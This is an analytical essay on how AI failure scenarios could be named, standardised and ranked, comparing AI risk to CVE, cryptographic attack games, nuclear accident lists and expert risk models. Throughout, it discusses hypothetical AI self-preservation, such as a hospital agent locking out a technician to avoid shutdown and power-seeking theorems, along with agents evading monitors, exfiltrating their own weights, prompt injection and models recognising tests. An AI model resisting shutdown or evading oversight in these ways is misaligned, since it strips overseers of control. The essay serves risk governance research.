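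Institutions also needed something to work on. MITRE could draft a list of 663 flaws in a few months because tools already detected many of them. Mann and Christey thought the tools had come to describe flaws at roughly the same level of detail, though no one had planned it. That level was more specific than a general type of mistake but less specific than one fault in one program. When board members disagreed about whether two entries described the same flaw, they could look at the software.

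The second premise is therefore incomplete. Evidence gave security specialists flaws and attacks to point to, and institutions replaced their private names for these with shared ones. The specialists had most of the evidence more than 20 years before they had the shared names, which suggests that the institutions were scarcer than the evidence.

### Who could do this for AI

AI risk assessment today resembles vulnerability scoring in 2003. The EU Code leaves its methods undefined, and Jackson and colleagues find much the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul. Companies' policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. The concern is real, but two companies can apply the phrase to the same test result and reach opposite conclusions.

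Several bodies could fill part of the gap:

| Body | Could it issue names? | Could it require their use? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the AI centre at NIST | Yes, and it has begun to define incidents | No, its practices are voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Yes, in guidance to developers | Partly, within the EU |
| California and New York | Only through definitions in law | Yes, for the developers their laws cover |
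| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Yes, among its members | Only by agreement |
| White House accord of September 2026 | It sets up no body to do so | No, it is voluntary |

CAISSI's position is the closest to MITRE's in 1999. According to ExecutiveGov, it developed the October practices on control incidents with the NSA and CISA, and drew on its own secure tests of advanced models. A NIST consortium group that works on how to monitor and contain agents commented on the practices, and could grow into something like the CVE board. But CAISSI has to follow the executive order on "super intelligence", and European regulators may hesitate to adopt names from an office whose basic vocabulary depends on the president. Numbering the scenarios would avoid some of this trouble, because people could write "scenario 14" without accepting an American term.

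The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the five. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could ask developers that follow the Code of Practice to report their tests under common scenario numbers. Requiring them to do so would be harder, because the Code is voluntary and the AI Act does not prescribe a list of scenarios.

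Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, so they could probably agree on names for failure scenarios faster than governments could. If they kept the list to themselves, outsiders could not use it to check a company's claims, which was also the problem with the copyrighted databases of 1999. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six companies had signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors will need to know what to audit, which could create demand for a list of failure scenarios.

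That demand may be weak, because there are so few developers. In 1999, customers ran security tools from several suppliers and had to combine the results. Five AI developers' scenarios make only ten pairs to translate between, which a few analysts could manage, and most customers never need to combine safety tests from two developers. Auditors, independent testers such as METR and AISI, insurers, and buyers choosing between models do need to compare them, but they have less influence over developers than the card companies have over shops.

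Commercial secrecy need not stop developers from naming failure scenarios. An entry for the hospital lockout could read, "An agent with administrative permissions prevents an authorised person from stopping it." A developer could report that it had tested for this without publishing its prompts or anything about how it trained the model. The makers of CVE also considered whether a public list would help attackers, and decided that the benefits were greater. For biological weapons, a government body could keep the test details secret and publish only the name and a one-line description.

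Choosing the level of detail would be harder. Security scanners already used a common level, but AI developers have no equivalent tools. "Dangerous capabilities" is far too broad to test, and an exact prompt for one model is too narrow to reuse. The first editors would have to choose a level themselves and expect to revise it.

A plain list should cost little compared with what developers spend on training, but it matters who pays. A list that depended on one government could suddenly lose its funding, as the CVE program nearly did in April 2025. If developers alone funded it, people would be suspicious whenever it left out an embarrassing scenario. Several governments and a levy on developers could fund it together, provided that the developers did not control the board that votes on entries.

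A large customer could act before any of these bodies did. One hospital has little influence over an AI company, but a national health service could use its contracts to require suppliers to run the numbered lockout test on each new model and publish the results. This would need no new law, and suppliers would not have to agree that the scenario is likely.

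## Agreement on threats that have not yet occurred

A health service that made suppliers run the lockout test would be preparing for an event that no hospital has reported. Cryptographers and nuclear engineers also agreed on which attacks and accidents to prepare for before anyone had suffered them, so agreement does not always require observed cases. They had other grounds for agreeing, and AI researchers may or may not have an equivalent.

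### A definition in the form of a game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker picks encrypted messages, gets the victim's machine to decrypt them, and uses the results to read a different message.

RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this can work. It encrypts a message *m* by raising it to a public power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by a public number *n*. With *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, the message 7 becomes 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. An attacker who intercepts the 13 multiplies it by 2³ to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 49, and asks the victim to decrypt 49, which looks harmless. The answer is 14, which she halves to get the original message without ever asking about 13. The textbook version of Rabin's scheme is even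 weaker, because a single answer is enough to recover the secret key, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Wonk post* (2018).

Cryptographers define security against such attacks as a game:

1. The defender creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends encrypted messages, and the defender decrypts them.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
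4. The defender secretly picks one at random, encrypts it and hands over the result.
5. The attacker can ask for more decryptions, but not of that result.
6. She guesses which message the defender picked.

Lecture slides from Georgia Tech define the attacker's *advantage* as the difference between how often she names the first message when it is the right answer and how often she names it when it is the wrong one. If those rates are 80% and 30%, her advantage is 0.5. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero. A scheme is secure if every attacker with reasonable resources has an advantage close to zero.

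Shoup, in *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, dates the basic definition, in which the attacker gets no decryptions, to 1984. A version without step 5 followed in 1990, and the full game in 1991. (The 1990 version covers what cryptographers call a lunchtime attack, as if somebody used a colleague's computer over lunch and lost access before the interesting message arrived.)

None of these definitions required an attack to have happened. Two cryptographers could disagree about whether anyone would ever mount such an attack and still agree that an attacker could win the game against RSA as described above. For better schemes, a designer can prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Such a proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of, provided the attacker has only the powers the game allows, which exclude methods such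 as bribery.

### Bleichenbacher's million messages

People often considered RSA's weakness to chosen-ciphertext attacks purely theoretical, because real servers do not decrypt messages for strangers. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information about the decrypted message, not the message itself.

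His example was SSL 3.0, which protected traffic between browsers and websites. Before encrypting a message, the browser put it into a standard format that began with the bytes 00 and 02. If the server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it sent back an error. An attacker could intercept a message, multiply it as in the example above, send it to the server and see whether an error came back. If none did, she knew the multiplied message started with 00 and 02, which limited what the original could be. She then tried another multiplier, chosen based on the earlier results. Towards the end, each success cut the remaining range roughly in half.

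A random number starts with the right two bytes only about once in 65,536 attempts, so the attack requires many messages. Bleichenbacher estimated about 2²⁰, or just over a million, for a common key length, and about 8,000 for keys of an unusual length. He tested the algorithm and it worked. Even if a server's error messages didn't reveal why it had rejected a message, an attacker could still infer the reason if the server took longer to reject correctly formatted messages. Versions of this flaw persisted in web encryption for many years.

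The theorists had agreed on the danger seven years earlier, but many internet software developers had not acted on it. They needed a demonstration, which a researcher could provide before any criminal exploited the flaw.

### Quantum computers and the disputed date

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that could let a large enough quantum computer factor big numbers quickly. RSA depends on such factoring being hard. In the example above, anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the secret key, and real keys are safe only because *n* is hundreds of digits long. Shor's algorithm would also break the other main public-key systems in use today.

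Nobody is known to have built such a machine. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, says only that one may arrive in the coming decade. Experts disagree about the date, but governments are replacing the old methods anyway. NIST published three standards in August 2024, after a process that Vought says took ten years and in which outside cryptographers tried to break the candidates. One standard lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two are for digital signatures. The second signature standard is slower and produces much larger signatures, but it relies on different mathematics, so it can serve as a fallback.

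The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets the current US deadlines. The most important federal systems must use the new methods to establish keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. Vought gives the remaining civilian systems until 2035, which according to The Hacker News (2026) had been the target for the whole government since 2022. National security systems follow a separate track.

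People who dispute the date can agree on these steps because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its systems, and its records must stay secret for 30 years. If it starts in 2026, it sends its last record under the old method in 2031, and that record must stay unreadable until 2061. Someone who expects the machine in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2055 should both tell the hospital to start at once. Only someone confident that the machine will not exist before 2061 can recommend waiting. Signatures probably have the later deadline because nobody can forge one until the machine exists.

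The agreement also holds despite uncertainty about the remedy. Vought describes the new algorithms as "believed to be" secure enough, and allows agencies to combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. These combinations are complicated and costly, but they protect against a mistake in the new mathematics.

Shor's proof shows which cryptographic systems a large enough quantum computer would break, and well-tested physics describes how such a machine would work. The remaining dispute is mostly about engineering. In AI, by contrast, people who disagree about when loss of control might happen often also disagree about how it would happen and what would prevent it.

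### Accidents that a regulator put on a list

In the early decades of nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required plants to be able to withstand a set of events called *design-basis accidents*. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives examples including a major break in the cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and a loss of outside power. A meteor strike was possible, but the AEC did not consider it credible, so designers could ignore it.

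The list of credible accidents was based on engineering judgement. It worked as a common standard because designers had to satisfy the regulator even when they thought an accident on it was absurdly unlikely, as they often did. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute in the late 1960s about a reactor that fails to shut down when something goes wrong. General Electric put the chance below one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Even the lowest of the experts' estimates was about 40 billion times higher than the company's, but everyone knew which failure they were arguing about.

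### Working out an accident in advance

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the chance and consequences of a serious reactor accident. The AEC's leaders hoped the result would reassure the public. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published his findings as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

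Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows it forward, branching at each safety system depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in ten years and then needs at least one of its two diesel generators. Each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the plant is left without power

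0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 times a year

or once in 100,000 years. Now add a one in 1,000 chance that a mechanic has made the same mistake on both machines. The chance that neither starts rises to about 0.0011, and the plant loses all power about once in 9,100 years, 11 times as often. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The calculation requires no record of past meltdowns, but it does require figures for ordinary generators, pumps and mechanics.

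The results surprised the team. Experts had long spoken of a serious accident as a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, though with milder consequences than people had feared. Most of the risk came from small leaks of cooling water, human error and common-cause failures. The regulator's agreed list had directed attention mainly to large pipe breaks, which contributed little of the risk.

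### The critics and Three Mile Island

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. The NRC then appointed seven experts to review the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the method sound but much of the execution poor. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They found that data were missing and that the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. They held that no set of trees can be complete, so analysts can at best show that what they left out is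 small.

EPRI, the nuclear industry's research institute, judged the study more favourably. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps failed, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed, but cooling water escaped through it for hours. The operators, misled by the instruments, turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

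Rasmussen's team had identified this type of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, and had correctly expected the containment building to hold most of the radioactive material. But they had analysed only two reactors, both of a different design, and their trees had no branch in which operators turned off vital pumps because of a misleading meter, as they did in this accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks and human error, even though its own study had shown that both were important.

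The accident was stronger evidence for the scenario than for its estimated probability. Large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was under 2%, and even at four times that rate it was only about 7%. A single accident cannot show whether the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low.

The accident restored support for risk assessment. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of the method, and by 1982 the agency was using it to set priorities. As with Bleichenbacher's attack, specialists had already described the danger, and a real case persuaded others to act.

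### What took the place of incidents

| Threat | Basis for agreement before it happened | What people still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-ciphertext attack | A definition, and proofs about which schemes meet it | Whether it mattered in practice |
| Quantum computers | A proof, together with a physical model of the machine | When the machine will exist |
| Design-basis accidents | A regulator that fixed the list | How likely each accident was |

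The Reactor Safety Study had a physical model, based on knowledge of how pumps and pipes worked and how they could fail. The EU and California have already set short lists of AI risks by law or official code, but those lists name broad dangers and do not describe a sequence of events that a tester could reproduce. People who distrust regulators would find a reproducible demonstration more persuasive than an official list.

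### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known attempt at such a proof concerns loss of control. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to seek power whatever its goal, because survival and resources help with most goals. Others replied that a machine need not share the human desire for power. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

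The model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the states each action can lead to. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, and its definition does not involve any feelings about being switched off.

Suppose the hospital's agent can accept a shutdown, which leads only to the state "off", or stay on and end up in one of three other states. For simplicity, only the final state counts. There are 24 ways to rank the four states. "Off" comes first in six of them, so staying on is optimal for the other 18, or 75%. If staying on could lead to 99 states instead of three, it would be optimal for 99% of the rankings.

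Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's numbers among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They define the *power* of a state, roughly, as the best result an agent could get from it, averaged over many reward functions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes averages 0.75 and a single outcome averages 0.5, so staying on gives the agent more power.

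The controversy is over how the theorem applies to trained agents, not over its mathematics. One objection is that developers do not pick goals at random. If the hospital's supplier has successfully trained the agent to rank "off" first whenever a technician gives the order, the 18 other rankings do not matter. A defender can reply that nobody can yet verify which ranking a model has learned, so it helps to know that most rankings favour staying on. But that reply depends on an assumption about how training goes wrong, which is not part of the theorem.

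The result also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. If the modeler splits "off" into four states by what the agent finished before stopping, staying on leads to only three of seven outcomes and is optimal for 43% of rankings. The best reply to this objection is that an agent that stays on can usually switch itself off later, so it keeps those outcomes too. This is often true, but the modeler has to check it for each environment.

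Real AI systems do not follow optimal policies either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the result to any decision-making process that somebody can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the agent's goal. If one set of outcomes is larger than another, most settings lead to the larger set. This covers a much wider range of systems, but it is still a result about most possible settings, and training does not choose settings at random.

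Finally, power in this sense can be harmless. A robot that charges its battery keeps its options open, but that is not a loss of control. The theorems do not show whether people would get hurt or could still stop the agent. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

The encryption game covers every attacker with the stated powers, so nobody has to predict which one will appear. Because the power-seeking theorems cover most goals rather than all of them, researchers need to know how a particular agent got its goal to apply them to it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can accept the whole proof and keep the same estimate. The theorems give researchers a reason to test whether agents resist shutdown, but they can't establish how much weight the lockout scenario deserves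 relative to a bioweapon scenario.

### Narrow failures that could have a proof

A narrower claim can avoid the question of what the agent wants. For the hospital, the claim could be that no command the agent issues can remove the technician from the list of administrators. In the corresponding game, the agent may send any command through its own account, and it wins if the list changes. If the operating system enforces permissions correctly, an agent without permission to change the list loses however clever it is. Engineers would have to prove that the operating system does this, which is difficult but much easier than proving something about a language model.

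A game much like the ones cryptographers use could define a leak of patient data. The attacker writes two versions of a patient's record, and the hospital secretly gives one to the agent. The attacker then sends the agent documents with hidden instructions, reads its replies, and guesses which version the agent has. The hospital wins automatically if it never lets an agent with access to records reply to strangers, but this makes the agent less useful. If the agent may reply, the hospital can only test it against attacks the hospital knows about.

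Simple arithmetic could take the place of a proof for the theft of a model. If the model's weights take up one terabyte and the data centre's outgoing connection allows one gigabyte a day, sending out a full copy would take 1,000 days, whether the thief was a spy or the model itself. A sceptic and a worried researcher can both check this figure and see that it assumes the weights can't be made much smaller and there is no other way out.

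Such specifications need a complete list of permitted moves and a clear rule for who has won, and open-ended failures have neither. Nobody can list every sentence that might persuade a tired help-desk employee to suspend the technician's account. People also don't agree on what would count as losing when the hospital's staff slowly forget how to work without AI.

Several groups are adapting nuclear methods to AI, where it is again difficult to list failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide their errors, and that the reasons for the models' decisions are opaque. An engineer can test a pump for the failures in a fault tree, but there is no comparable list of the ways an agent's judgement can fail.

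A regulator could still list open-ended failures without proof, as the AEC did with broken pipes. That would give developers a common set of cases, but the AEC concentrated on large breaks and gave too little attention to small leaks. An AI list could have the same flaw if it included a model that copies itself across the internet but left out a convincing phone call to the help desk.

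## Ranking scenarios by expert judgement and risk models

A regulator that lists AI failures has to decide which to include, and an auditor with a small budget has to decide which to test first. Neither can estimate how likely a catastrophe is by counting past ones. They can instead break each scenario into steps, ask experts how likely each step is, and calculate the likelihood of the whole scenario from those estimates, much as the Reactor Safety Study did for meltdowns.

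### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, with cyberattacks as the test case.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour types of attack that have happened often. They concede that this preference biases the selection towards familiar dangers.

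Next they split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They then break the chance of success into a separate chance for each step of the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate, but two experts may picture different ways of carrying out the same step, and their combined estimates may then describe an attack that could never happen.

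The third step is a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI, which comes from past attack rates and case studies. Take ransomware, with invented numbers. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year. They get into the network half the time, spread through it in 40% of those cases, and extract a payment in 10% of the cases that remain. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. If each success costs the victim $500,000, the yearly loss is

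100 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $20 million

An expert reviews each baseline. To test whether one reviewer was paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false probabilities.

In the fourth step, the researchers choose test results that could indicate how much AI helps. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because they consider reports of real AI incidents too scarce. They rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty.

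Experts then link the tasks to the factors. Typically, they suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers, then estimate again. In the ransomware example, they might conclude that a model of a given ability would attract 20 more gangs, raise the number of attempts to 25 per gang, and raise the chances of success at the first two steps to 60% and 50%. The overall chance of success would rise to 3% and the yearly loss to $45 million.

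The last step replaces these single figures with ranges. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range one expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different values and experts. This produces a spread of possible losses, which can show, for example, that there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $100 million a year.

Murray and colleagues believe that the method also suits loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method would need some changes to handle the hospital lockout. For instance, the lockout has no baseline, because a hospital without an AI agent can't be locked out by one. The researchers don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, so it probably can't handle the case of the hospital whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI.

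### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used ATT&CK's tactics as the steps of each attack. Their two benchmarks were Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities.

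In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise losses considerably further. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. These figures assume that attackers get round all of a model's safeguards and that defenders do nothing new. The AI labelled "current" is now more than a year old.

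The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts.

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. The groups differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

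The human experts' answers also had problems. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every assumed level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have been less confident, but only some were.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the October 2025 AI appeared to reduce the loss. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. A baseline with a small chance of an enormous loss has a high average, and cutting off that extreme lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. So at least part of the reduction probably comes from the method.

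Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. That requires the errors to be similar across scenarios. If the simulated experts underestimate everything by a factor of ten, the order is still right, but it may be wrong if they underestimate ransomware by a factor of ten and espionage by a factor of two. Nobody can yet tell whether the errors are similar, because the human experts estimated only one scenario.

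### Networks, bands and scores

Krystal Jackson and others proposed a different model in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). It uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events and conditions in which an arrow from one to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. SaferAI's method also uses such a network, but mainly to follow the steps of one attack. Jackson's model covers more of the surrounding system, including what defenders do. It is meant to calculate the probability that a threat has crossed a fixed threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing an AI model.

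The number of probabilities such networks need grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the standard version has trouble representing attackers and defenders who respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their account of the workshop.

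*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, starts from the AI system. An assessor lists what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect, then traces paths between these features and harms in both directions. The assessor considers incompetence as well as competence, so the hospital's agent might do harm because it is good at keeping itself running or because it is bad at recognising duplicate scans. A method that begins with an attacker and a target could easily miss the second danger.

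Wisakanto's assessors place each likelihood in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. This better reflects how little anyone knows, but it doesn't rank scenarios within the same band. Murray and colleagues also find that the approach produces a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios.

A CVSS-style score would take much less work than any of these models. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026, assesses vulnerabilities in AI systems and concentrates first on agents. A hospital might use it to rate a flaw that lets a stranger's hidden instruction reach its AI agent. But the hospital couldn't use it to rate its own overdependence on AI, and like a CVSS score, it can't help anyone rank the lockout against a bioweapon.

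*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader score. It sorts more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group's score combines likelihood and impact, then adjusts for factors such as regulation and where the system is used. The paper presents the score as filling a gap that CVSS and other tools already fill in cybersecurity, although CVSS measures severity, not risk. Because the groups come from recorded incidents, the score is likely to be weakest for failures that haven't happened yet.

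### What 22 experts left open

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who largely agreed that the field needs several models rather than a single official one. Two models can give different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same precaution above another, and for many decisions that ranking is enough.

They did not settle which kind of diagram suits which risk, or how to compare results from groups that use different kinds. They also had no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Several participants' concerns suggest that, because every model leaves some paths out, the totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. That would make it hard for a regulator to use them to judge whether a system is safe enough.

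Most current risk models also treat their steps as independent, which is seldom realistic. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. A shared ability like this can raise the total risk, much as the mechanic's repeated mistake did for the two generators. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, because the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

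The hardest open question is how to validate a risk model. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but a model of an AI catastrophe can't be checked that way until one has happened. The participants suggested testing parts of a model, for example by comparing its estimates with experiments in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. They also left open how far to trust AI models that simulate experts. Such a model may share the blind spots of the AI models it assesses, and a more capable one might have goals that lead it to bias its estimates.

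### Three sensible experts and no ranking

Even with perfect models, combining people's judgements can fail. Suppose three experts rank an AI-assisted bioweapon (A), an attack on a power grid (B) and an agent that nobody can stop (C). The rankings are invented:

| Expert | Most important | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first and third experts put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The first and second put B above C, so B beats C. A should then rank above C, but the second and third experts put C above A. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking of the three.

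A majority of experts can rank scenario A above B, a majority B above C, and a majority C above A, even when no expert has made a mistake. More discussion will help only if somebody changes their mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If three people ranked three options at random, it would occur one time in 18.

A chairman could force a result by holding the votes one at a time, but whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the group first chooses between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

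Another rule, the Borda count, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. SaferAI's researchers use it to merge several rankings of benchmark tasks. Here it gives every scenario three points, which at least describes the disagreement fairly. But under this rule, removing one scenario can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three of five experts rank the scenarios A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A gets six points, B seven and C two, so B comes first. If C is removed, A beats B by three points to two, though nobody has changed their opinion of either. A ranking of AI dangers could change in the same way if an editor merged two entries near the bottom.

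### When a wide range changes the order

Asking for numbers avoids the circle, because an average of numbers always gives an order. The order may still be fragile. Suppose scenario A would cost $10 billion, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Its expected loss is then between

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

and

0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year.

Compare it with three other scenarios on whose figures, for simplicity, everyone agrees. All the numbers are again invented.

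| Scenario | Yearly probability | Harm | Expected yearly loss | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4% | $5 billion | $200 million | Depends on A's probability |
| C | 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion | Always worse |
| D | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Always less bad |

C ranks above A and D ranks below it whichever expert is right, so only the order of A and B is in doubt. A ranks above B only if its probability exceeds 2%, because 2% of A's $10 billion loss equals B's expected loss of $200 million. The experts therefore don't need to settle whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%, since A ranks below B in either case.

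Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle whether A ranks above B, because the order depends on which average is used. If three experts put A's probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, which makes A's expected loss $370 million and ranks it above B. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for figures that differ by large factors, is 1%, which makes A's expected loss $100 million and ranks it below B. Few readers of the final ranking would notice which average was used.

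Even a large uncertainty may not affect how two scenarios rank if it comes from a step they share. Suppose both require an agent to get past its monitor, and experts put the chance of that anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. If the first scenario would then cost $10 billion and the second $5 billion, the first has twice the expected cost at every point in the range, because the same uncertain probability multiplies both figures. A model that includes the shared step can show this, while two separate guesses at the scenarios' total probabilities would hide it.

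### Objections to the numbers and the lists

Many people distrust figures like these, and the workshop participants worried that a detailed model built on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy. Defenders of such models reply that words such as "significant risk" are no more accurate, only harder to prove wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, somebody has to explain why. Giving ranges also helps, but SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and probably miss some of the rare, enormous losses. The defence is convincing when the figures are used to compare two precautions against the same attack, but much less convincing for a claim that extinction is 0.3% likely.

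The estimates also depend on people who may be badly calibrated. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, which nobody can check for catastrophes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, and the Hugging Face attack could easily have this effect. Experts can at least practise on questions whose answers can be checked. SaferAI's researchers plan to publish predictions before experiments on AI-assisted hacking take place, and one of their models already predicts a rise in ransomware attacks large enough for security companies to notice. Accurate predictions would justify more trust in their cyber figures, but would be weak evidence for estimates of loss of control, because an expert who understands ransomware may have no special insight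 into it.

Once a list is public, developers may prepare for the cases on it and neglect the rest. That preparation can still be useful. If a developer makes sure that a technician can always stop the hospital's agent, patients benefit even if the developer only wanted to pass the test. It becomes a problem when a model learns to recognise the test. Testers can vary the details from one run to the next and reserve part of their budget for cases that aren't on the list. Developers will still focus more on listed dangers, as they do now on the benchmarks customers use to compare them.

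The most serious objection to an early standard is that it may preserve its authors' mistakes, as the American list of reactor accidents did with its large pipe breaks. An AI list written in 2024 might have left out agents that pass messages to one another. The experts at the workshop generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, should trigger a revision regardless of schedule. A list is easy to revise while it only requires developers to run tests and publish the results, but much harder once contracts and fines depend on a particular score, because somebody then profits from every number in it. That is another reason to publish results before anybody sets a pass mark.

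### A ranking or a required set

A single ranking helps people decide where to spend the next dollar. A government that can fund only one research programme needs something like it, and so does an auditor who can afford only one investigation. People who test safety methods want to know where a method works and where it fails, and they can learn that without knowing which failure is the most important.

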